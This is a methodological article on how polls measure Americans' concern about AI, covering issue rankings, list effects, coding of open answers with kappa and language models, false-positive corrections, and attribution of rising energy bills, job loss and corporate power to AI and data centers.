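AI comes fourth. It would also have come fourth if both people had put it there, so you can't tell from the rank that one of them cares about AI much more than the other. With dozens of issues, pollsters usually show each person only some of them and combine everyone's choices in a statistical model, but the same logic applies.

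### What AI's rank says about the amount of concern

Blue Rose Research used this method in one deck and ranked AI 29th of 39 issues. Its *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026), a March deck prepared with the climate coalition America Is All In, ranked AI 30th of 40. The question was which issue people believed was "the most important facing America today". Both decks describe AI as the issue that had gained the most.

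AI's ranks of 29th and 30th don't show a decline. Ten issues ranked below AI on both lists, so the extra issue on the longer list may have ranked above it. It's also unclear which ranking is older. The rank of 30th had already appeared in a February 18 deck from Climate Power (2026), a group that campaigns for climate policy. The slide with the rank of 29th has no clear date, though the surveys on the next slide are from January.

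Gizmodo reported that AI had overtaken guns, climate change, child care, gas prices and abortion. Navigator's December list had three of those issues above AI: climate change at 16%, guns at 13% and abortion at 8%. The surveys weren't taken at the same time, but the difference in methods could produce this disagreement by itself. Best-worst scaling subtracts the share of people who call an issue least important from the share who call it most important, while a question with five picks counts only the people who pick the issue. Suppose that 20% of people call climate change the most important issue on the screen whenever it appears and 40% call it the least important, and that the figures for AI are 5% and 10%. Climate change scores −0.20 and AI −0.05, so AI ranks higher even though four times as many people put climate change first. A candidate looking for voters who care intensely about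 an issue would learn more from Navigator's list.

AI can rise quickly in the ranking partly because people have become less interested in something else, since every screen adds one "most" and one "least" and the scores always balance out. An issue that starts near the bottom also has more room to climb. A higher rank means that AI has gained on other issues, but it doesn't measure how many people are worried. The difference in score between 29th place and 20th could be small or large.

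*Polling as Propaganda* (2026), by ITIF, a technology-policy think tank in Washington, called Blue Rose's work on AI "a Democratic Party messaging document". ITIF objected to questions that made people choose between helping workers and letting technology companies profit, and to a test advertisement claiming that AI would eliminate 75% of jobs within five years. These are serious problems for anyone using the answers to guide policy, but they matter less for the ranking, which uses a short, neutral question. The decks don't give the question order, so earlier loaded questions could still have put AI in people's minds before they ranked it.

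### Two problems at a time

*Polarization over the Priority of Political Problems* (Lauderdale and Blumenau, 2023) reduced the task further by showing people only two problems at a time. In January 2023, 2,304 Americans and 1,763 Britons each judged six random pairs from a set of 41 problems, and could answer that the two were about the same. In the American sample, each pair came up only a handful of times on average under any one wording of the question, but each problem appeared about 225 times against a variety of others, which is enough to estimate its place in the ranking.

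The researchers used a Bradley-Terry model, which gives every problem a score and predicts each choice from the difference between the two problems' scores. If problem A usually beats B, and B usually beats C, the model can place A above C even if hardly anyone compared them directly. Beating a serious problem also counts for more than beating a trivial one.

Lauderdale and Blumenau randomly assigned people to one of three questions: which problem was worse, which was a worse problem in their country, or which should be the higher priority for government. The ranking changed considerably with the question. Averaged over the two countries, a single person dying in a shark attack ranked 13th of 41 when people were asked simply which problem was worse, but shark attacks ranked last as a national problem. Rising prices moved from 20th to second.

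Their explanation is that people can judge a national problem by multiplying how bad each case is by how common they think it is:

*S* = *N* × *D*

Here *D* is the badness of one case, *N* is how often it happens and *S* is the size of the national problem. The value of government action, *G*, also depends on how much the government can do about it, *E*:

*G* = *E* × *S*

None of the 41 problems mentions AI, so the experiment doesn't show where AI would rank. The formulas suggest why the wording could matter a great deal. Human extinction would be worse than anything on the list, but someone thinking about the country's present problems could rank it low, as with nuclear war. Losing a job to software is far less terrible but may seem much more common. Navigator asks about priority and Blue Rose asks about importance, and a voter who is sure that AI is dangerous but thinks Congress can't do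 anything about it might rank it high as a problem and low as a priority.

The experiment also found that American liberals and conservatives largely agreed about which individual events were worst, but their rankings of national problems were only weakly related. An average ranking of American priorities may therefore describe neither group well. The experiment found no comparable split in Britain.

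### Do lists manufacture concern?

A skeptic could say that AI gets 7% or 16% only because a pollster brought it up. Listing an answer can greatly increase how many people choose it. In a classic experiment by the survey researchers Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser, people were asked the most important thing for children to learn to prepare them for life. When given a list, 61.5% chose "to think for themselves". Without a list, 4.6% gave that answer.

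Including AI on a list evidently doesn't lead many people to put it first when they can pick only one issue. AI was the first choice of 1% of respondents in both Navigator's May survey and Echelon's June survey, while technology was at or below 1% in Gallup's open question in both months. Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 2,000 voters an open question in the same week that Echelon finished, and its table of answers has no row for technology.

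Listing AI makes more difference when people can choose several answers. AP-NORC's open question and Navigator's list each allowed up to five answers and ran on the same days in December 2025. AP-NORC's combined category of technology, social media and AI got 3%, while AI alone got 7% on Navigator's list.

Offering a list did not raise the numbers for every issue. In AP-NORC's poll, 44% of adults mentioned immigration in their own words, while 27% of registered voters picked it from Navigator's list. Health care was almost level, at 41% and 42%. The comparison is rough because the polls covered different populations and AP-NORC combined several kinds of answers under each heading. Still, it suggests that lists raise the numbers for issues people tend to forget and somewhat lower them for issues already on their minds.

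People also don't choose items just because a pollster lists them. Shark attacks ranked last in Lauderdale and Blumenau's ranking of national problems, even though they appeared as often as the other problems. Pollsters could add a similarly trivial item to their lists, use its share to estimate roughly how many picks were careless, and subtract that from AI's share.

Seeing AI on the list also cannot explain the increase from 7% to 16%, because Navigator listed it both times. ITIF criticized Blue Rose but accepted that the public's underlying anxieties about AI were real.

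Defenders of lists argue that open questions understate concern because people forget things. The gap between AP-NORC's 3% and Navigator's 7% supports them, but it is only a few points. But in *Do Open-Ended Questions Measure "Salient" Issues?*, Geer (1991) tested open questions in an experiment and found that, on balance, the answers reflected people's important concerns. If that holds for AI, many of the people who pick it only when they see it on a list are really concerned about it, but less than about the issues they volunteer.

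### One worry in several boxes

A list can also make a concern look smaller by splitting it into parts. WashU's survey counts individual words, and at most 7.5% of people in any round named "inflation" as the country's most important problem. At most 5.7% named "economy", and "cost of living" was counted separately. Napolitan groups all such answers under one heading, which received 36% in mid-December 2025.

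Navigator's battleground survey accidentally demonstrates how adding similar options to a list can divide responses. In February 2026, 23% of voters chose "threats to democracy" as the top priority for Congress. In May, Navigator Research added "integrity of elections" and "reining in government overreach" to the list. Threats to democracy fell to 12%, while the new items got 5% and 6%, for the same total of 23%. The survey also switched to a different set of districts in May, so the exact match is partly luck. Still, someone reading only the figures for "threats to democracy" could conclude that concern about democracy had halved.

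A list can also split concern about AI among several items. Suppose 12 of 100 voters worry mainly about what AI will do to them. Three choose "artificial intelligence", five who fear for their jobs choose "jobs and the economy", and four with rising utility bills choose "the cost of living". The AI item gets 3%, although 12% of the voters worry mainly about AI. A single item called "AI, including its effects on jobs and bills" would count all 12 together, but it might also attract people who worry about their jobs and don't blame AI.

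Letting people pick several items reduces the problem, because the insurance clerk can choose both AI and jobs. But adding the items together would then count her twice. In Navigator's May survey, 16% of voters named utilities among their two biggest personal costs, on a separate list that didn't include AI. Adding that 16% to AI's 1% would be a mistake, because utility bills can be high for many reasons besides AI.

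Navigator could learn something from answers it already has by reporting how many people chose both AI and jobs.

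## How can coders find AI in answers about something else?

If a pollster has kept respondents' own words, researchers can reread answers about jobs or prices for mentions of AI that the original coders had no reason to record. The number they find depends on what people said and on the coding instructions. Because such mentions are rare, it also depends heavily on how often coders make mistakes.

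### Writing the codebook

A codebook defines each category and gives examples of answers that belong in it. Researchers usually write one by reading a sample of answers and revising the categories when an answer fits badly. In *A Golden Era for Open-Ended Questions?*, Hudde and Taflinger (2026) developed one this way for a survey in which 1,419 Americans aged 20 to 33 explained why they would or wouldn't date a supporter of the other party. They coded answers separately, compared their decisions, adjusted the categories, and repeated this until they agreed. They ended up with 15 categories and about two pages of instructions.

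A codebook would have to specify which words count as AI. "ChatGPT" obviously does, but "robots", "automation", "computers" and "tech" may not. If the codebook doesn't cover these words, coders will classify them differently. The safest solution is a separate category for answers that mention machines or automation without naming AI, so that analysts can report the total with and without them.

If a coding scheme has no category for AI, even an explicit mention of AI gets coded as something else. In July 2024, researchers at NORC tested a chatbot that asked the most-important-problem question online and sorted the answers during the conversation. Its list of 20 issues included jobs, economic inequality and corporate power, but not AI (Barari, Angbazo and colleagues, 2025, *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing*). Respondents who rejected the chatbot's choice of category saw the same list,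 so someone who had typed "AI" would not have found it there.

### One answer coded three ways

Suppose a respondent says, "companies are replacing people with machines and the rich keep the money". If the codebook allows only one code, the coder could justify coding this as jobs, inequality, corporate power or technology. Coders commonly break the tie by taking the first problem mentioned, which here is "jobs", so the record omits both the machines and the rich.

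A coder who can assign several codes to an answer first splits it into two statements, "companies are replacing people with machines" and "the rich keep the money", and codes them as jobs and inequality. This records both problems but leaves out the machines, because the respondent named them as a cause and the codes cover only problems. Adding "technology" as a third code would record that the respondent mentioned machines, but not that they saw them as a cause of job losses. Someone who said "no jobs, too much inequality, and my kids are always on their phones" would get the same three codes.

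The third method records the problem, its cause and the culprit separately.

| Statement | Problem | Cause | Culprit |
|---|---|---|---|
| "companies are replacing people with machines" | Job loss | Machines (AI not named) | Companies |
| "the rich keep the money" | Inequality | Not given | The rich |

When an answer blames machines for lost jobs, coders preserve that link only if they record the problem and its cause together. An analyst can then pull out every answer that attributes job loss to machines and decide whether to count "machines" as AI. Who or what the person blames is also worth recording, since someone who blames companies may want different laws from someone who blames the technology.

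The coder left one cause blank. "The money" could well mean the wages companies save by using machines, but the respondent didn't say so. Coders who fill in such gaps from their own knowledge of the economy will record more concern about AI than people expressed.

The extra detail makes it harder for coders to agree. If two coders agree 90% of the time on each of the three columns, and their disagreements are unrelated across columns, they will agree on a whole row only about 73% of the time.

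### Measuring agreement

To check a codebook, researchers have two people code the same answers independently. The simplest measure is the share of answers on which they agree, but it can be badly misleading when few answers mention the subject. Suppose two coders read 100 answers and mark whether each mentions prices and whether it mentions AI.

| Subject | Both say yes | Only coder A says yes | Only coder B says yes | Both say no |
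|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices | 48 | 2 | 2 | 48 |
| AI | 1 | 2 | 2 | 95 |

The coders agree on 96% of answers for both subjects. For AI, however, they would have agreed almost as often by marking three answers each at random. Cohen's kappa takes this into account:

κ = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) ÷ (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>)

Here *p*<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each coder says yes. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

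For prices, each coder says yes half the time, so chance agreement (*p*<sub>e</sub>) is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, and kappa is (0.96 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = 0.92. For AI, each coder says yes 3% of the time, so chance agreement is 0.03 × 0.03 + 0.97 × 0.97 = 0.9418, and kappa is (0.96 − 0.9418) ÷ 0.0582, or about 0.31.

The low figure reflects a real problem. Between them, the two coders marked five answers as mentioning AI, but they agreed on only one. But a kappa based on so few cases is unstable. If coder B had replaced one of the answers only she marked with one that only coder A marked, kappa would have been 0.66. Researchers therefore need to double-code far more than 100 answers to judge a rare category, and they should publish the counts along with kappa.

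High agreement and a low kappa also occur together in practice. In *Can AI interview?* (Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues, 2026), two coders rated the relevance of interview answers from 1 to 5. They gave the same score 93% of the time, but a version of kappa for ordered scales was only 0.41, because almost every answer got a 5. The researchers concluded that the answers were overwhelmingly on topic, but that the ratings were little use for distinguishing between them.

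### What archives keep

The Most Important Problem Dataset covers more than 850 surveys of over a million Americans from 1939 to 2020 and sorts their answers into 110 categories. Its compilers mostly had to work from the pollsters' own categories because the respondents' original words were not available. Pollsters often grouped uncommon answers to save space. For example, a January 1982 poll by CBS News and the New York Times had a category called "Other domestic/disabled people, poor, welfare, unions, crime".

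The dataset's first release gave each category a single code. The second release codes each part of a category separately and, in this case, gives each of the six parts a weight of one-sixth. The parts come from the pollster's label, and a person in that category may have said only "crime". The same method would divide the 3% in AP-NORC's category "Technology/social media/AI" into 1% for each subject, even if nearly everyone in it had written about AI.

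Equal weights show the uncertainty but don't reduce it. About 53% of respondents in the dataset are in categories that combine several problems. Older, poorer and less educated people are more likely to be in these categories, so the archive is least precise about their concerns.

The dataset is useful for tracking familiar problems over eighty years and for comparing states or groups of voters. We can't use it to count how many people who named unemployment blamed machines, because that information was usually lost before the compilers started work. The data also end two years before ChatGPT's release.

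The Weidenbaum Center at WashU had the actual words of its 10,492 respondents. It counted words and pairs of words, then merged expressions with the same meaning. "Income inequality" and "wealth inequality" became "inequality", and "food prices" became part of "cost of living". "Elon Musk" and "Musk" were also merged, but there is no merged entry for AI. The program would have counted an answer of just "AI", but AI isn't among the common terms that the center discusses.

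The counting rules are also poorly suited to linked mentions. To avoid counting both "illegal immigration" and "immigration" in the same answer, the center dropped single words that were part of a pair. Applied strictly, that rule would split "AI replacing workers" into "AI replacing" and "replacing workers", and would not count "AI" alone. The center looked for synonyms only among pairs that made up at least 0.1% of answers, or about 20 of the 19,514 it collected over six rounds. Less common phrases about AI would not have been grouped together.

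Better rules would recover some of these mentions, but probably not many. Half the answers were no more than two words long and three-quarters were no more than five, and few people can name both a problem and its cause in two words. The center also tried topic modeling, which groups words that tend to occur together, but the answers were so short that it put "crime" and "healthcare" in the same topic. Searching for "AI", "automation" and "data center" would still take little work. Since the last round was in May 2025, the search would mainly provide a baseline for later surveys.

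### From hand labels to language models

*Measuring issue salience* (Messing 2011) used supervised machine learning to code answers to the most-important-problem question. People label a sample of answers, and a program learns which words go with which labels and then labels the rest. The program can use only the labels in that sample, so one trained on answers from 2011 might classify "automation" as a complaint about jobs, but it couldn't have put anything in a category for AI unless someone had already created one.

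Large language models can instead follow a written codebook with few or no labeled examples, so coders can add a category for AI by writing a sentence or two. In *Do AIs know what the most important issue is?*, Mellon, Bailey and colleagues (2024) tested this on the British Election Study, which asks people for the "single most important issue facing the country". They compared several coding methods with the original human coder, using 50 categories.

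| Coder | Agreement on all answers | Agreement on answers not seen in earlier rounds |
|---|---|---|
| A second person | 94.7% | 88.6% |
| Best language model (Claude 1.3) | 93.9% | 80.9% |
| Best supervised program | 93.5% | 77.8% |

The supervised program in the last column had learned from about 576,000 labeled answers, while the language model had only the instructions and three examples of the response format.

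The lower figures are the better guide for AI, because complaints about it are new and people haven't settled on standard phrases for them. Mellon and colleagues also had to mention Russia's invasion of Ukraine in their instructions to the models, because it happened after most of the models' training data ended. A codebook for AI would need similar updates as new products and companies become familiar.

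Even an accurate model will lose linked mentions if its instructions allow only one label per answer. In this study, the models sometimes returned several labels anyway, and the researchers kept only the first. If a model had labeled the answer about machines and the rich as "jobs" and then "technology", the researchers would have dropped "technology".

Newer models do well on harder material. *An Empirical Investigation into the Utility of Large Language Models* reports that the best models reached 97% accuracy on straightforward survey questions and 88% to 91% on ones that needed more interpretation. In the dating survey, Hudde and Taflinger compared their own coding with that of language models and two student assistants. The students had kappas of 0.65 and 0.66, and the best model, Claude 4.5 Opus, had 0.72. Nearly all the models improved when the researchers gave them 200 hand-coded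 answers as examples.

In the dating survey, each company's more advanced models were more accurate, and developers have since released stronger ones, so today's models would probably do better. But the models tested made most of their mistakes on answers that people also disagreed about.

### When false alarms outnumber real mentions

An error rate that would hardly affect a count of answers mentioning prices can badly distort a count of answers mentioning AI. Suppose 2% of 10,000 answers, or 200, mention AI. A model that catches 90% of these (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 2% of the other answers (its false-positive rate) would flag 376 answers, 180 correctly and 196 wrongly.

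| | Flagged as AI | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer mentions AI | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Answer doesn't mention AI | 196 | 9,604 | 9,800 |
| Total | 376 | 9,624 | 10,000 |

The model flags 3.8% of answers as mentioning AI, almost twice the true share. More than half of the flagged answers are false alarms, because the model could wrongly flag any of the 9,800 answers that don't mention AI but could correctly flag only the 200 that do.

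Anyone who knows the two error rates can correct the total. Epidemiologists use the same formula when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

true share = (measured share − false-positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

In this case, (0.0376 − 0.02) ÷ (0.90 − 0.02) = 0.0176 ÷ 0.88 = 0.02, which recovers the true 2%. The formula corrects only the total and doesn't show which of the 376 people mentioned AI, so an analyst who studied the ages or voting habits of all 376 would mostly be describing people who hadn't mentioned it.

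The corrected share also depends heavily on the assumed false-positive rate. If the analyst assumed 1% instead of 2%, the corrected share would be 3.1%. If she assumed 3%, it would be 0.9%.

Hudde and Taflinger suggest checking a model by hand-coding a random sample of about 200 answers. That is reasonable for common categories, but here the sample would contain only about four real mentions of AI and four false alarms. Four false alarms among the 196 answers that don't mention AI are compatible with a false-alarm rate anywhere from about 0.8% to 5.1%. At the top of that range, the formula would give a negative estimate of how many people mentioned AI.

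For a rare subject, it is better to have someone read every answer the model flagged. Reading 376 short answers takes an afternoon, and removing the false alarms leaves 180 real mentions, or 1.8%, which is close to the true share. The reader can then check a random sample of the unflagged answers. A sample of 1,000 would contain about two missed mentions, enough to show that the model missed some but too few to estimate the total precisely.

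Changing models can also create a false trend. If next year's model had a false-positive rate of 3%, the measured share would rise from 3.8% to 4.7% even if people gave the same answers. A pollster who switches models should recode the old answers with the new one before reporting a change. Coding can also vary when the model stays the same. When Hudde and Taflinger ran GPT-5.2 on the same answers three times, any two runs agreed on only 92% to 94% of them.

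### Asking what is behind the answer

People mention AI far more often when an interview gives them more room to talk about the economy. In July 2026, less than 0.5% of adults gave Gallup an answer about technology. That month, the University of Michigan's *What Americans are telling economists about AI, inflation and the economy* (2026) reported that about 13% of people interviewed for its consumer survey brought up AI without being asked about it. Virtually no one had done so a year earlier, but the share had been at least 10% for three consecutive months.

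This is the best evidence so far that many people connect AI with the economy even though they don't name AI as the country's most important problem. The 13% includes both people who expected AI to help the economy and their investments and people who feared that it would eliminate jobs, make it harder for young people to find work or use too much energy. The university didn't publish separate figures for the two groups. A codebook for these interviews needs a column for whether the person is hopeful or worried, so that coders don't count optimism about AI as concern.

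Gallup could learn more from its question if it also asked, "What is causing that?" The clerk would probably mention the software her employer is testing, which a coder could record as a linked mention. The warehouse supervisor would say "imports". The high school teacher would explain why prices are high, so coders would still miss her separate concern about AI.

In an experiment by Barari and colleagues, one group of respondents got a vaguer follow-up, "Could you be more specific?", after nearly every answer. Their answers became more specific and more often included reasons. The added burden was modest: the average conversation took six minutes instead of three, and the first follow-up made people 2 to 3 percentage points more likely to quit. However, the added words were much like those other respondents had used, so the researchers suggested that people might not be raising new ideas.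 For example, someone who says "jobs" might just add "good jobs around here". Asking what is causing the concern is a more direct way to find out whether it involves AI.

Asking "What is causing that?" can also give respondents an idea they didn't already have, because the question implies that there is a cause and that they should know it. A person who has never thought about why jobs are scarce may say "AI" because of a headline he saw that morning. He does attribute the scarcity to AI, but his answer doesn't show that AI was behind his worry before the interviewer asked.

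"Is AI part of the reason?" is much riskier, because many people say yes to whatever an interviewer suggests. In the same experiment, the chatbot asked another group whether it had classified their answers correctly, for example by asking whether an answer was generally about jobs. Respondents confirmed 95.9% of its choices on the most-important-problem question, but human coders who reviewed a sample agreed with only 79.7%. Respondents know better than coders what they meant, so politeness may not explain the whole gap. But if it explains even a fraction of those 16 points, polite yeses would far outnumber the unprompted mentions of a subject that only 2% of people bring up themselves.

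A confirmation question can also hide a mention of AI. If the clerk's colleague typed "AI is taking office jobs" and the chatbot asked whether her answer was about jobs, she would truthfully say yes, and nothing in her reply would prompt the chatbot to record AI as well.

Interviewers powered by language models can now ask follow-up questions based on each answer. In *AI Conversational Interviewing*, Wuttke, Lang and colleagues (2026) used one to interview 571 people in Germany about migration. They instructed it to stay neutral and let people elaborate. They point out that people with the same score on a survey scale may have very different reasons, such as a housing shortage or views absorbed from family. The same method could separate people who say "jobs" and mean AI from those who mean trade.

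AI interviewers need close supervision. Wuttke and colleagues tried switching from GPT-4o to GPT-5 but went back because GPT-5 produced too many follow-up questions and the interviews ran far too long. Guven and colleagues randomly assigned 41 students to text interviews with either a person or a small language model. Students interviewed by the model received more than twice as many questions and wrote about 65% more text. The researchers found no difference in how specific the answers were, but the study was too small to rule out a sizable one. They also had to discard the model's first four interviews because it kept repeating questions and, in one case, wrote long passages unrelated to the interview. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), a review of AI voice interviewers, called the quality of follow-up questions written by language models unclear.

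Using an AI interviewer creates a further difficulty for research on concern about AI. A person who has just agreed to be interviewed by an AI about the country's problems has already been reminded of AI as a possible answer. In all three of these experiments, respondents knew before they started that they were or might be talking to an AI. This did little harm there because none of the experiments set out to count mentions of AI.

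A pollster could measure that effect with a split-ballot experiment. One random group would answer the most-important-problem question and a fixed follow-up, "What is causing that?", on an ordinary web form. A second group would answer the same two questions from an AI interviewer, with the usual notice. A third would get the web form with "Could you tell me more about that?" as the follow-up. Comparing the first two groups would show how much the AI interviewer and its notice add to mentions of AI, and comparing the first and third would show how much asking about causes adds. Coders should also note whether people mentioned AI before or after the follow-up, because only the earlier mentions are comparable with Gallup's.

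## Do people blame AI for lost jobs, inequality, electricity bills and corporate power?

A worry about electricity bills counts as concern about AI only if the person connects the two, for example by blaming a higher bill on data centers rather than on the power company's profits. Pollsters look for this connection with attribution questions, which ask people what causes a problem or what effects they expect something to have. In 2026, many Americans blamed data centers for their rising energy costs. Most also expected AI to be bad for jobs, but hardly anyone who had been laid off blamed it.

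### Causes, reasons and correlations

A pollster can start from the problem, by asking whether someone's electricity bill has gone up and why, or from AI, by asking what it will do to bills. Starting from the problem is better for finding concern about AI that people express as concern about something else, because someone who expects AI to raise bills may have no trouble paying their own.

Analysts also use less direct evidence, which is easier to misread.

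| Evidence | Example | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| A stated cause | The homeowner says her bill went up because of data centers. | She may never have thought of data centers until the pollster listed them. |
| A reason for opposing something | A resident says he opposes a data center because it will use too much water. | The pollster raised the subject, and he may not otherwise worry about it. |
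| A correlation between two attitudes | People who dislike AI are more likely to oppose data centers. | Something else, such as distrust of large companies, may produce both attitudes. |

Researchers can tell directly that AI is part of a person's worry about something else only if the person names it as a cause. That answer alone doesn't show how large a part AI plays. For example, a homeowner may blame data centers, the power company and the weather for a high electricity bill.

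### Electricity bills

In March 2026, Pew Research Center asked 1,753 adults whether their home energy costs had gone up over the last few years. It then asked the 75% who said yes about six possible reasons for the increase (Kennedy and Kikuchi, 2026, *Many Americans hold utility companies responsible for their rising home energy bills*).

| Possible cause | Major | Minor | Not a cause | Unsure |
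|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilities seeking higher profits | 64% | 21% | 5% | 10% |
| Growing energy use by data centers | 43% | 23% | 9% | 26% |
| Cost of grid upgrades and expansion | 40% | 30% | 10% | 20% |
| Regulation by government | 35% | 26% | 15% | 24% |
| Storms and other extreme weather | 27% | 37% | 23% | 13% |
| The household's own higher use | 13% | 34% | 46% | 6% |

The question went only to people whose costs had risen, so the 43% who called data centers a major reason make up about 32% of all adults. Adding those who called them a minor reason brings the total to about half of adults. Some of these people were probably guessing, since more people were unsure about data centers than about any other reason on the list.

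People whose costs had gone up a lot also chose most of the reasons more often than people whose costs had gone up a little. For example, 74% of the first group chose utility profits, compared with 52% of the second. Someone angry about a high bill may therefore agree that data centers are to blame without having a particular grievance against them.

Other polls also find that people most often blame utilities. In November 2025, Consumer Reports asked 2,146 adults what was driving up their energy costs, and the most common answer was utility profits, at 49%. Cygnal's *The New Politics of Power* (2026), a national poll of 1,500 likely voters by a Republican firm, found that 38% blamed utilities first for rising bills.

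Blame was split more evenly in the House districts that Navigator surveyed in February. *Battleground Views On Utility Costs and Data Centers* (Boudreau, 2026) reports that 37% of likely voters blamed utilities for rising costs and 33% blamed industries that use a lot of energy, "like data centers, cryptocurrency, and artificial intelligence". The 33% therefore includes anyone who blames only bitcoin mining. Among people who said they lived close to a data center, 44% blamed these industries. They were only 8% of the sample, or about 120 people, so that figure could be off by about nine points in either direction.

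People who mention data centers can also disagree about who is at fault. Money 105.5's *Many voters blame AI data centers for rising electricity costs* describes a poll that offered two separate answers, one blaming the data centers and the other blaming companies for using them as an excuse to raise profits. One or the other was chosen by 33% of Republicans, 41% of Democrats and 37% of independents. But 20% of Republicans, 24% of Democrats and 22% of independents blamed the companies, so only 13% to 17% of each group blamed the data centers themselves. Voters who think the power company is lying about data centers are complaining about corporate power, and a law limiting data centers wouldn't address that complaint.

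Many people expect AI to raise their energy bills even when the question doesn't mention data centers. When Blue Rose Research asked, 53% said it was true that more use of AI would certainly increase their electric and energy bills. When the statement explained that more AI means more data centers, 59% agreed, and the share who were unsure fell from 34% to 29%. Both statements are leading, however. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used a more neutral question in February and March, asking what impact AI would have on household utility costs over the next ten years. Only 38% expected a negative impact, while 22% expected equally good and bad effects and 26% weren't sure.

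*Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative* (Kennedy, 2026) reports that the share of adults who called data centers mostly bad for home energy costs rose from 38% in January to 50% in August. Unlike Pew's March question, this one began with data centers, so it doesn't show how many people were thinking of their own bills.

### Lost jobs

People fear losing jobs to AI much more than they report having experienced it. In a Gallup survey described in *Workers who don't use AI more likely to be laid off* (Revell, 2026), 1% of laid-off workers gave AI or automation as the main reason they had lost their jobs. Workers commonly cited restructuring and the elimination of their positions.

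Some of those explanations may hide AI's role. If the insurance company replaces its claims department with software, it can call the change a restructuring, and the clerk may know only what she read in the letter. The question also covered only the main reason, so it left out anyone who thought AI had merely contributed. But workers can't blame AI unless they suspect it was involved, and very few of those laid off seem to have strongly suspected it.

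Workers who still have jobs are more worried. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27% of workers feared technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points in a year. In February and March, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked adults whether they worried that AI could cost them their job or reduce their hours. Of all adults, 29% were very or somewhat worried and 30% weren't working, so about 41% of working adults were worried. In a June Reuters/Ipsos poll, 53% of respondents worried that AI could put jobs in their household at risk, according to Europe Sun's *Reuters/Ipsos poll finds growing anxiety over AI adoption*.

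These figures differ partly because the questions cover different harms and different people. Losing some hours is less serious than becoming obsolete, and a household can include several workers. A retired father with no job of his own can still worry about his daughter's.

People are more pessimistic about the country's jobs. In June and July, 58% of adults told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that AI would have a negative impact on employment over the next ten years, and 12% expected a positive one. A smaller share, 38%, expected AI to harm utility costs. If beliefs about AI's effects were enough to make people express concern about AI as concern about something else, more of it should appear as worry about jobs than about energy.

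All the questions about fears name AI or technology, though. None of them asks people who see a problem with jobs what is causing it, as Pew did for bills. A pollster could ask people who think jobs are hard to find whether imports, immigration, interest rates, weak consumer spending or AI is a major reason.

Without a question about whether people blame AI, analysts have to guess from two trends. *Concern about finding a job is spiking* (Brown and Rothschild, 2026) reports a survey of 5,062 adults from the week ending October 4, which found rising concern that people who want work can't find it. In July 2022, 27% were very concerned. The article suggests that fear of AI may already be weakening people's confidence. That is plausible, because worry about AI and jobs was growing too, but a weak job market would raise concern about finding work even if nobody had heard of AI.

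People may also blame the wrong thing. Wu (2022), in *Misattributed Blame?*, analyzed the 2016 American National Election Studies, a large academic survey of voters. She found that workers whose jobs were at higher risk of automation were more likely to oppose free trade agreements and favor immigration restrictions, even after she accounted for the usual explanations for those views. Mutz (2021), in *(Mis)Attributing the Causes of American Job Loss*, examined Americans' tendency to blame trade for factory job losses that economists attribute mainly to automation.

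Wu's result is a correlation between people's occupations and their opinions, so it doesn't directly show what any worker blames. Both studies also predate ChatGPT, which has made it much easier for office workers to imagine being replaced. But if the pattern still holds, AI could eliminate many jobs while polls show more anger at trade and immigration but little more concern about AI.

### Inequality and corporate power

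Nancy Antunes, a retired Democrat in Massachusetts, told the Associated Press that decisions about data centers "are being made for the company, not for the community". *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental impact of AI* (Ramakrishnan and Sanders, 2026) quotes her, but her complaint is about who decides, and she could have made it about a warehouse or a mine.

Polls on inequality also often leave it unclear whether people blame AI. In December 2025, Blue Rose Research asked 6,260 people to choose between two views of the country, neither of which mentioned AI, and 64% said that things in America "are rigged for the elite". In January the firm asked 5,008 people whether decisions about AI should be left to a small group of private technology companies, and 69% agreed that they should not. The firm's deck presents the two results as evidence that distrust of elites is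 "supercharging" fears about AI, but they come from separate surveys, so they can't show whether the same people hold both views.

The breakdown by vote suggests that the two attitudes are less closely related than the deck implies.

| Blue Rose item | All | Harris voters | Trump voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| America is rigged for the elite | 64% | 88% | 41% |
| AI decisions should not be left to a few tech companies | 69% | 72% | 68% |

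Harris voters were more than twice as likely as Trump voters to call the country rigged, but almost equally likely to agree with the statement about AI. If people's answers about AI mainly expressed general resentment of elites, the second row should show a much larger gap. Many Trump voters think the country is mostly fair and still don't want a few companies to decide how AI develops. However, the statement about AI is easy to agree with, and people who agree may not care much about the issue.

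Fortune's *Data center opposition goes national despite only 8 percent living near one* (2026) reports the most direct evidence on inequality. The consulting firm Milltown Partners surveyed 6,872 registered voters about reasons to oppose data centers, and 59% objected that corporations would take most of the gains from AI. These voters connected AI with unequal wealth, but because the question was about data centers, their answers don't show that they thought of AI when they complained about inequality in general.

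*Data Center National Polling* (2026) reports a July survey of 2,202 registered voters that Morning Consult ran for Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a group that campaigns for AI regulation. Eighty percent agreed that large technology companies have too much power over local communities when negotiating data centers, including 48% who agreed strongly. The question gave only one side, so the share who agreed strongly is the safer figure. Nearly as many voters were very concerned that companies negotiate data center deals without public input (50%) as were very concerned about higher bills (53%).

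People who distrust "tech companies" don't necessarily dislike the best-known ones. In another survey in December 2025, Blue Rose Research found that only 27% of people trusted tech companies a lot or some to do the right thing in developing AI, but 78% viewed Google favorably and 76% viewed Amazon favorably. Both companies develop AI and build data centers. OpenAI had 29% favorable and 36% unfavorable, and 79% hadn't heard enough about Anthropic to say. A company's popularity is a poor guide to how people feel about its power, because someone can like Amazon's deliveries without wanting it to make decisions about AI.

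### Why people oppose data centers

In March 2026, Gallup asked 1,000 adults whether they would favor or oppose "the construction of a data center in your area to support artificial intelligence". *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reports that 71% were opposed, including 48% strongly.

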